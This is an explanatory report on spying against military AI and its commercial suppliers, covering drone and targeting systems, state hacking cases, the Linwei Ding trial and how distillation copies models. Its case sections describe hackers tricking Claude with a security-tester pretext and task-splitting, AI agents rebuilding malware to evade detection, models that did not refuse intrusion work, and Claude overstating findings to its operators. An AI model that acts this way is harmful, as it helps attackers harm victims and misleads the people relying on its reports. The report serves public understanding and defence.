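# Spying on Military AI and the Race Not to Fall Behind

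## What is military AI, and what would a spy want from it?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, or that others build for them. It ranges from a circuit board that costs $50 to $100 and steers a small drone into a truck, to an American command system with more than 100,000 users. States have long spied on each other's weapons, and they now also spy on military AI systems and the commercial AI that many of them are built on. Much of the value of these systems is in computer files, which a spy can copy without removing the originals, so the owner may never notice.

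Nearly every such system is built around a model, a program that gets its abilities from training on examples, unlike older software, which followed rules an engineer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and the best known come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

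### What armed forces use

The war in Ukraine has made drone guidance the most familiar kind of military AI. Pilots there fly most small attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera, and enemy jamming cuts the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, flies the last 500 metres itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which the pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the stick. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington think tank, explains the mechanism. One algorithm follows the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.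 According to the study, autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have reason to speak well of the product.

Target recognition is the earlier step of finding something to aim at. The Ukrainian ZIR kit is a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap. Its model picks out infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks and locks on from about a kilometre away. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, nobody has fielded a drone whose onboard systems can handle a whole mission alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

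Ukraine uses a system called Griselda to analyse intelligence. It transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, extracts names and places, and links them so that analysts can see patterns. Its findings go onto the army's shared digital map, and drone crews then check them. Griselda's founder, who has a commercial interest in the system, told CSIS that it removes an estimated 99 percent of the human labour.

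The best-known planning aid is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It draws on more than 150 sources of data, including satellites, drones and radar. The screen outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and the software proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Anthropic's model Claude worked inside Maven during the 2026 war against Iran. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets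 in 38 days. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones. Palantir maintains that humans select and approve every target. Other planning aids are still experiments, such as COA-GPT, which drafts courses of action for army staffs. It was part of a large exercise in California in July 2026, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

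Cyber tools are the hardest military AI to see from outside. The Financial Times has reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, uses Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work at the agency to adapt it.

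### How such a system comes together

Builders start from a base model. For a drone, this is usually a small vision model, because it has to run on a cheap chip in flight, and it is often adapted from open-source software. For a headquarters, it is more likely to be a company's large language model.

The next element is military data, which civilian models mostly lack. A team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has built what it calls a universal military data set of battlefield footage, with equipment labelled to a common standard. A drone maker can request footage that matches its camera and flying height, and train on it inside the ministry's protected system without taking the footage away. The team also found that several small models, each trained for one type of footage, performed better than a single large one.

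*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that data is the only truly distinctive ingredient of AI. The basic designs of neural networks date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the chips and code are of familiar types, so systems differ mainly in the data they were trained on. This argument fits a drone's vision model well but a frontier model less well, because frontier developers also guard their training methods and spend enormous sums on computing. Secret data is also harder to train on. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that his department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and it is asking Congress to pay for government-owned ones.

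The rest is software, chips and a lot of integration work. ZIR's makers use ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, but still need several weeks to a month to fit their kit to a new type of drone. Thunderforge, a planning system for American commands in Europe and the Pacific, began as a prototype contract for parts from several firms. DefenseScoop (2025) lists AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) from Scale AI, a software platform from Anduril and language models from Microsoft.

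Much of this starts from commercial products because they already exist and someone else has paid to develop them. Free vision software keeps down the price of single-use drones. Skydio, an American drone maker, first developed its tracking software to follow athletes. AI companies also have advanced models that the agencies want and have not built themselves. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* cites a Politico report that a task force is to bring models from OpenAI, Google and others onto the most secret American systems. DiMolfetta (2026) is headlined *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A spy interested in an army's AI therefore has reason to look at its suppliers as well.

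### What there is to steal

A state may want to copy a rival's system, defeat it, or judge how good it is. These aims require different material. A general can hide tanks from a drone without knowing how to build one, and a ministry deciding how much to spend on its own AI may need only an accurate test report. There is little public evidence of how spies use what they collect, so the uses in the table are mostly inferred from how the systems work.

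| What a spy might take | To copy | To defeat | To judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, given the hardware to run them | Yes: the thief can search for inputs that fool the model | Yes: the thief can run its own tests |
| Training methods | Yes: they save failed experiments | Slightly | Partly: they show how fast the rival can improve |
| Military data | Yes: it can train an equivalent model | Yes: gaps in the data are likely blind spots | Partly |
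| Source code and development kits | Yes | Yes: they expose flaws and control signals | Partly |
| Hardware designs | Yes | Yes: they show what to jam and which suppliers to cut off | Partly: they set limits on range and computing power |
| Test results | Slightly | Yes: they record known failures | Yes, better than anything else short of the system itself |
| Plans for use | Slightly | Yes: they show where and when to expect it | Yes: they show how far commanders trust it |
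| Staff knowledge | Yes: much of the craft is never written down | Depends on the person | Yes |

Weights serve all three aims because they give white-box access, meaning knowledge of a model's numbers and design, while an ordinary user sees only its outputs. With the weights of a target-recognition model, an army could test thousands of paint schemes on a computer instead of learning which ones fail by losing tanks. Ukrainian makers encrypt the software on their drones for the same reason. CSIS reports that an enemy can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, and that encryption considerably slows the copying of its software.

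A model's test results may be worth almost as much as its weights to a military defending against it. The Ukrainian data team keeps a separate set of images for checking its models, in which the same Russian tank appears in different colours, under camouflage, behind bushes and beneath anti-drone netting. A spy who obtained the models' scores on these images would know which disguises work against them.

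Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, whom the company links to the Russian state, who stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. A development kit is the package of code and documents that lets other engineers build on a product. The hackers spent several days taking it apart and recovered the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. They also exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. This material could help a rival copy the system or help an opponent decide which supplier to pressure. Anthropic does not report any theft of the vision model's weights.

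Knowledge in people's heads is harder to secure than any file, and few people have it. If half a dozen engineers adapt a model for an intelligence agency, each of them knows what the model does badly.

### Where espionage stops

Espionage is the secret collection of protected information for a state, by people or by hacking. A state can learn a great deal about a rival's AI without espionage. Officials gave the figures for Maven's users and targets at a public conference, and Palantir uploaded a talk in which Stanley showed screenshots from the system. Collecting public information like this is called open-source intelligence, and it is legal almost everywhere.

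Buying and downloading also differ from spying. Anyone may download ArduPilot or an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has published the weights. A front company that buys restricted chips may break export law, but it has not stolen secrets. Armies also study captured weapons, which is an ordinary part of war. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* mentions two Russian technical reports on a damaged Bumblebee, a Ukrainian drone with AI guidance, which Russian troops had recovered at the front.

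The line between espionage and breaking a commercial AI service's terms of use is blurred. A customer can break those terms by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, or by using the service for a forbidden purpose. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) reports a case of forbidden use, in which the user tracked American warships with Claude's help but stole no part of Claude. The drone hackers broke Anthropic's rules by running their operation through Claude, and they also committed espionage against the drone firms.

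The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 treats stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government as a separate and more serious crime than stealing them for private gain. An engineer who takes files to a new employer abroad may be guilty only of the lesser crime, even if the files turn out to be very useful to that country's army.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence behind claims of spying varies widely in strength. A conviction at trial is the strongest, because a court has heard both sides and found the case proved beyond reasonable doubt. It establishes that a particular person took particular things, but seldom what a foreign army did with them. It is also only as reliable as the court, and Russia and China usually try spying cases behind closed doors, where outsiders cannot check the evidence. A guilty plea is almost as strong. The defendant admits to stated facts, often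 in return for a lighter sentence, but any charges that prosecutors drop as part of the deal remain unproved.

An indictment is an accusation, which an American grand jury can approve after hearing only the prosecution and finding probable cause. In cases of state hacking, the accused often live abroad and never face trial. In a government advisory, one or more agencies publicly blame a state or a group and describe its methods. The agencies risk their reputation if they are wrong, but they rarely publish the intercepts or sources behind their judgement, and they also want to embarrass rivals.

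Companies now make many of the attributions, or judgements about who was behind an operation. They can see records on their own systems that nobody else can, and they usually base their judgements on language, habits and choice of victims. In the drone case, Anthropic cites a Russian-speaking operator, targets that would interest Moscow, and a match with public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. The inference is reasonable but well short of proof. Organisations can also word their attributions differently. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a hacking campaign that ran on Claude to a "Chinese state-sponsored group". MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking methods, lists the same campaign under a "likely China nexus" actor, a term that could also cover hackers whom Beijing neither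 paid nor directed.

Press reports from unnamed officials are the weakest of these sources, though they are often the only evidence of what American agencies do themselves. Reports are more reliable when the reporter has seen a document. Reuters, for example, reviewed the letter that made Maven a permanent Pentagon programme before writing the story that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). No published document supports the account of Mythos at the NSA, and the account leaves unclear whether Anthropic's engineers take any part in live operations.

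## What spying on military AI has come to light?

Public evidence of spying on military AI itself is thin. The clearest case, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, is the theft of the drone vision kit. In most of the other known cases, the targets were drone makers, defence firms or government agencies, and nobody has shown that the spies were after AI. But in several of them, the spies used AI to do much of the work. Two of the cases have led to criminal charges. The evidence for the rest comes from what companies and officials have chosen to disclose.

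| Case | Who is accused or suspected | Part played by AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006: drone-component makers and Ukrainian officials (2026) | Hackers linked to Russia | Target and tool | Company attribution |
| Organisations that use AI, some of them military (2026) | Chinese hackers | Target | Google research |
| Staff of a Palo Alto defence company (2026) | A Russian man | Neither shown | Indictment |
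| Delair drone factory, France (2026) | A Belarus-born man | Neither shown | Criminal charges |
| GhostShell: Ukraine's drone suppliers (2026) | Unknown, Russia suspected | Neither shown | Security analysts |
| Operation DreamJob: European defence firms (2025) | North Korea's Lazarus group | Neither shown | Company attribution, high confidence |
| GTG-1002: about 30 organisations (2025) | A Chinese state group | Tool | Company attribution, high confidence |
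| Cairn attacks: 19 organisations, three in defence (2026) | Hackers linked to China | Tool | Company attribution, moderate confidence |
| US aerospace sector (2026) | Unclear | Tool | Google research |
| CIA, FBI and Department of Agriculture (2026) | Hackers linked to China | Tool | Officials quoted in the press |

### The theft from drone makers

The hackers in the drone case, whom Anthropic calls GTG-20006, took the vision kit and the component makers' mailboxes, and also targeted a military drone maker. Anthropic says they seemed especially interested in firmware, the software built into a device, for drone control and AI vision. That interest makes this a case of spying on military AI and not only on drones. The mailboxes may be worth more than the kit, since engineers tend to discuss a product's faults by email.

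Drones were one of the group's many interests. It targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a military education institute. It also hijacked WhatsApp accounts to copy conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. This looks like the work of an intelligence service that collects for many customers, only some of whom want drone technology.

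The hackers also targeted hotel guests. They broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi, redirected traffic through their own servers and tried to infect guests' phones and laptops. By combining hotel records with data from the devices, they could identify guests of interest, such as Ukrainian officials and employees of drone manufacturers. A drone maker with a well-defended office network could still lose secrets this way when an engineer travelled to a trade fair.

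AI agents built on Claude took part at nearly every stage. They researched targets, set up the infrastructure for fraudulent emails, ran some commands inside victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product began to detect one of the group's malicious programs, the agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on detection to slow spies down, because spies had to build new tools by hand each time they were discovered. Anthropic argues that this burden now falls on the defenders, "at least in theory". The human operators mainly chose the targets, reviewed the results and adjusted the agents' instructions. The group used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no sign that it had used the more capable ones.

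Anthropic's attribution to Midnight Blizzard is cautiously worded but fairly strong. The American and British governments tie that group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Microsoft, working from different data, had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks and linked them to the same hackers. The two companies may not have reached that view independently, since such companies share intelligence. Anthropic named none of the drone firms, which makes its account of the theft hard for outsiders to check. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Reuters story in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

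There are signs that Chinese hackers want military AI too, but few details are public. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites Google research from September 2026, which found that Chinese groups seeking private AI research and models targeted both AI companies and organisations that use AI, including military ones. The same article describes a group aligned with China that has tried since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. These specialists may know what Washington plans to restrict or buy, though they don't have model weights.

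### Spies on the ground

In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian man accused of watching the staff of a technology and defence company in Palo Alto, California. They allege that contacts on the messaging app Telegram recruited him, helped him cross illegally from Mexico and paid for his work. According to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, the contacts told him to visit a coffee shop near the company's office and photograph employees' laptop screens. They also allegedly had him place his computer near the company so they could connect to it remotely and try to collect information from employees nearby. On 3 September, prosecutors say, he followed one employee's car for nearly 30 miles, until she called the police. FBI agents later found about $18,000 in cash, a fake American passport and a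 notebook with the addresses of 10 employees.

The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026) lists the four counts against D'iu: conspiring to act as a foreign agent, acting as one without registering, stalking across state lines, and fraud with identity documents. None is for stealing secrets. The evidence that he worked for the Russian state looks weaker in the court papers than in officials' statements. Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026) reports that Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said the Russian government had allegedly recruited, directed and funded D'iu. The FBI's sworn statement relies on the contacts' remark that D'iu was working for "the Motherland" and on the scheme's resemblance to other Russian operations. An Associated Press story that WFTV carried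 noted that it was not immediately clear who had given D'iu his tasks, or whether he had a lawyer who could speak for him.

The charging papers do not name the company, but NBC News identified it as Palantir, citing three people familiar with the investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Russian man accused of spying targeted workers of Palantir*. Palantir did not immediately respond to CBS. Prosecutors say the contacts chose the company because it was helping Ukraine, but do not allege that the contacts wanted AI or that D'iu used AI.

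The other case with criminal charges is in France, where the public evidence is weaker. French authorities arrested a Belarus-born man on 3 June 2026 while he was filming a drone prototype. The Local's *France detains man on charges of spying on drone factory for Russia* (2026) reports the Paris prosecutor's allegation that he sent a video to a contact in Russia. The charge of passing information to a foreign power carries up to 15 years in prison. A source close to the case identified the site as Delair's factory near Toulouse, which supplies the French and Ukrainian armed forces. According to Reform.news' *Belarusian Citizen Detained in France on Suspicion of Spying*, prosecutors also say that the man carried "advanced equipment" and that witnesses had seen him near the factory several times before.

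The man denies spying. Nasha Niva's *Belarusian suspected of espionage in France tried to explain* (2026) summarises his testimony from the case file, which Le Monde had seen. He told investigators that he was looking for a garage to fix a flat tyre when he saw drones flying outside the factory. He said he filmed them for 55 seconds and sent the clip to his son, a student in Russia. The Russian phone number in the case belongs to the son. A day or two before the arrest, attackers had thrown petrol bombs at the same factory. The bombs failed to explode, and officials had not established any connection. Even if the prosecutors are right, a minute of film would show a drone's shape and how it handles, but reveal very little about any AI on board.

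### Hacking the drone suppliers

Ukraine's drone suppliers face repeated break-in attempts from GTG-20006 and at least one other group. A campaign that analysts call GhostShell began in February 2026. SOC Prime's *GhostShell (MB-0009)* (2026) describes documents faked to look as if they came from a Ukrainian drone company. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал identifies the company as Besomar and the recipients as defence and procurement bodies. While the recipient reads what looks like a guide to setting up a drone, hidden programs map the network, steal data and give the attackers control of the computer.

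24 Канал suspects Russian intelligence because of the choice of victims. The analysts were more cautious and kept GhostShell as a separate group. Attackers can easily fake the language of a document to shift blame, so the analysts relied on traces that are harder to forge, such as digital certificates and home-made encryption. The published accounts explain how the attackers got in but do not list anything they took. DomainTools Investigations' *Phishing Campaign Targets Defense and Aerospace Firms Linked to Ukraine Conflict* (2025) reported a similar operation that year, which used fake email login pages imitating those of defence and aerospace firms. It judged that the motive was espionage but did not attribute the pages to any particular group.

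North Korea is interested in drones because it is building up its own drone industry. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) describes attacks on three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe. The targets were a metal engineering company, a maker of aircraft parts and a defence contractor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Lazarus Group’s Operation DreamJob Targets European Defense Firms*. ESET, a Slovak security company, counts the attacks as part of Operation DreamJob, a long campaign in which hackers pose as recruiters. The victim receives an attractive job offer along with a program for reading it, and the program lets the hackers in.

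ESET is highly confident that the attackers belong to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, because the lures, the malicious software and the type of victim all match earlier operations. It is less sure what they wanted, but considers the theft of drone designs and manufacturing know-how "likely", partly because the word "drone" appeared inside one of the hackers' files. One of the companies also helps to make at least two drone models that Ukraine uses, and North Korean soldiers may have encountered these while fighting for Russia. ESET does not report which files, if any, the hackers took. The know-how it describes is about building aircraft, and it does not mention AI as a target.

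American agencies have given a similar warning about China. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (August 2026) accused a group of building tools that hide where an attack comes from. Hackers had used the tools against defence companies, among others. The agencies' summary describes a threat to the defence industry in general. Many drones and command systems now contain AI, so anyone who copies a defence supplier's files wholesale may well take some AI without looking for it.

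### AI agents as the spies' tool

The best-documented change in recent espionage is that spies now use AI as a tool. The first case to draw wide attention was GTG-1002, a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state group. The hackers used AI to target about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic did not report any theft of military AI.

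The hackers first deceived Claude by telling it that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by dividing each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company can see only what happens on its own service, so the estimate may leave out work that people did elsewhere, such as choosing the targets or exploiting the results.

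Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic's attribution of the attack also has gaps. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised Anthropic for coming forward but asked how it had identified the group as Chinese and which agencies and companies were on the list.

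By the summer of 2026 spies could get much the same help from free software and open-weight models. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) examines a series of attacks that used Cairn, a free program written for security testing. Cairn gives an AI model a goal, lets it take one action, records the result and repeats. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and broke into or took data from 10 of them. Seven of the targets were suppliers of chips and advanced manufacturing, and three were in defence or defence policy. The known loss in the defence cases is modest, at about 500 user records from a site connected to a defence-policy programme, some with American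 military addresses.

The attackers often typed little more than the target's web address and a one-line goal. They used models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek, and neither company's models refused. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, believes that a single operator or a small team ran everything, and it has moderate confidence that they were collecting intelligence with some link to China. It also found that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. Most of the weaknesses were familiar, such as poor passwords and old flaws that the victims had not fixed. People had also done some of the preparation, since one operation started with a supplier's shared passwords already loaded.

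Google's findings from the same months show how quickly the practice spread. In September 2026 its analysts reported that one Chinese espionage group had used Google's model Gemini to design an automated attack system, and that another had asked several American models for help with a similar one. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) adds that Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November Google had found a system that worked out what newly released software fixes repaired, then wrote and launched attacks, with no human involved in those stages. The system's operator seemed interested in French media and education websites, and nothing connects the system to military espionage.

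DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that the November report also covered the American aerospace industry. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* identifies the tool as Cairn. Unit 42 had traced the Cairn attacks it investigated to operators with a suspected link to China, but anyone can download the program, so its use does not show that the same people were responsible. These accounts describe AI as the means of attack and do not suggest that the intruders were looking for AI in the aerospace companies' files.

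The most prominent victims so far are American government agencies. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into systems that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers had used Artex, another program that automates attacks. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) also lists the Department of Agriculture as a victim. Dnews' *NYT*, a Greek summary of the newspaper's account, says the affected systems were an intelligence analysis system and the FBI's national crime database. It was not clear how far the hackers had got. Breaking into an analysis system could show China what American spies know, but the reports do not describe this as an attempt to steal AI.

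The attribution depends on officials who told the newspaper that they had become more certain over the preceding week. Artex is weak evidence on its own, because the FBI has warned that "a variety" of attackers now use it. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that warning and says a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their defences. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy said that China opposes hacking and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The FBI declined to comment.

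### Accusations in the other direction

President Trump responded to the December breaches by saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* quotes him as adding that the United States does it better. Presidents rarely acknowledge such spying openly, though Trump's remarks don't reveal what American agencies have taken.

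Chinese organisations have made more specific claims. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research for the Chinese military. In August 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China accused American intelligence agencies of using a flaw in Microsoft's email software to access a large Chinese defence company's systems for nearly a year. Both organisations are close to the Chinese government, so their claims deserve the same caution as an American advisory about China. The claims concern defence research in general, and AI was neither the stated target nor the tool.

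Russian defence companies are also under attack. *Trouble in the air*, by the French security company Intrinsec, describes several campaigns of fraudulent email against Russian aerospace firms and, to a lesser extent, makers of electronic-warfare equipment, which is used to jam drones. Most of the targets are under Western sanctions for supplying the Russian army. Intrinsec has high confidence that the attackers are pro-Ukrainian hacktivists, meaning politically motivated volunteers. It does not attribute the campaigns to Western or Ukrainian intelligence services. Information about jamming equipment would still be valuable to Ukrainian drone makers, because resistance to jamming is the main reason they put AI on their drones.

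### What the public record cannot show

The known cases are a poor sample of what spies do because they leave out every theft that nobody noticed. The AI agents in use today probably skew the sample further. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. Spies who work slowly and by hand are harder to spot, and an agency that had found a way into a secret weapons programme would have good reason to work that way. Undetected theft from AI companies is also plausible, since security reviews have reportedly found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to state hackers.

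Governments also keep quiet about much of the spying they discover. An agency that catches an intruder may prefer to watch them or feed them false information, and a public accusation can reveal how the agency found out. Secrecy is likely to be tightest around the most important military AI systems, such as target-recognition models and their test results, so the convictions that become public can give a lopsided picture. An American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets, but the secrets were commercial and prosecutors could discuss them in open court.

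Most of the companies that publish such research are Western or sell mainly to Western customers, so they see attacks on those customers first. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), a survey of state-linked hacking by a Japanese security company, has separate chapters on China, North Korea and Russia, and puts everyone else under "Other regions". Counting cases in such surveys would give the false impression that Western states hardly spy. The counts are just as unreliable as a measure of growth, because Anthropic and Google now publish regular reports on the misuse of their models, which reveal operations that would have gone unreported a few years ago. The two companies can report these operations because the hackers used their services. Spies who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with an AI company, so only the victim's own defences can detect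 them.

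## How do rivals draw on the commercial models behind military AI?

A foreign army can benefit from another country's AI companies without hackers like GTG-20006. An employee can carry secrets out, a foreign firm can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, and military researchers can use a model that is on sale or free to download. Most of the public cases involve transfers from American laboratories to China, and the evidence is weaker the more directly a case involves the Chinese armed forces.

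### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential details of its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and kept doing so for almost a year. Published counts of the files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and prosecutors showed the jury over 2,000 pages.

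The files described how to build an AI supercomputer, including Google's own AI chips, its systems based on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights, so nobody could have used the files to run a Google model, but the files could have helped someone build a supercomputer to train new models. That would be valuable in China, where American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, though a chip design is much less useful without a factory that can make the chip.

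By about June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. He founded a second company, Zhisuan, in 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document in which the company mentions its experience with Google's platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that Ding told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his identity card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned from Google in December 2023.

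A grand jury indicted Ding in 2024 for stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors added seven counts of economic espionage in February 2025. His lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the new counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reports that Chhabria refused because the law does not require a government to be involved. Prosecutors still had to show that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. They pointed to his application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai, where, according to the Justice Department, he wrote that his company's product would help bring China's computing power up to the international level.

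Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used" the documents, "never transferred them" and "never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury deliberated for three hours. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that it convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft.

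In August Chhabria threw out half of that verdict, the espionage convictions, and upheld the rest. He ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The timing probably mattered, because Ding applied to the talent programme later in 2023, after most of the copying. In the ruling Chhabria used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, takes to describe the theft. At the sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". He gave Ding a year less one day in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, adds that Ding must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution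 and a $2,500 fine.

The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions, which require no trial, on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

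So far, the courts have found that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that he did so for China. Nobody charged him with passing anything to the Chinese military.

### How distillation works

Distillation is harder to police than theft by an employee, because the copier can pay for access like any other customer. Engineers first used it to make models smaller. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced in 2015, a large "teacher" model labels examples and a small "student" model learns to label them the same way. The teacher gives each possible label a probability. For a blurred photograph, it might give 90 percent for a tank, 9 percent for a truck and 1 percent for a bus, which also teaches the student that tanks look more like trucks than like buses. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the following quantity, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match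 the teacher's (*y* runs over the possible labels).

$$-\sum_{y} p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(y)$$

Customers of a commercial language model usually see only its text, not the probabilities behind each word, but the text is enough to train another model. Suppose a company wants its own model to write better software. It collects many thousands of programming tasks, sends them to a stronger commercial model and saves the answers. It then removes the bad answers, for instance by running each program and keeping those that work, and trains its own model to predict the remaining answers piece by piece. This training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to write similar programs, including for tasks outside the collection.

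Filtering a model's answers can take a lot of work. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes a project at Xidian University with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. The researchers got eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Another Chinese team kept only answers that agreed with each other.

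Companies that copy a model value its reasoning most. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and engineers call this text the chain of thought. Training on it gives the weaker model a method it can use on other problems, not just the answer to one. A company can also use the stronger model as a grader. The weaker model attempts a task several times, the stronger model scores the attempts, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

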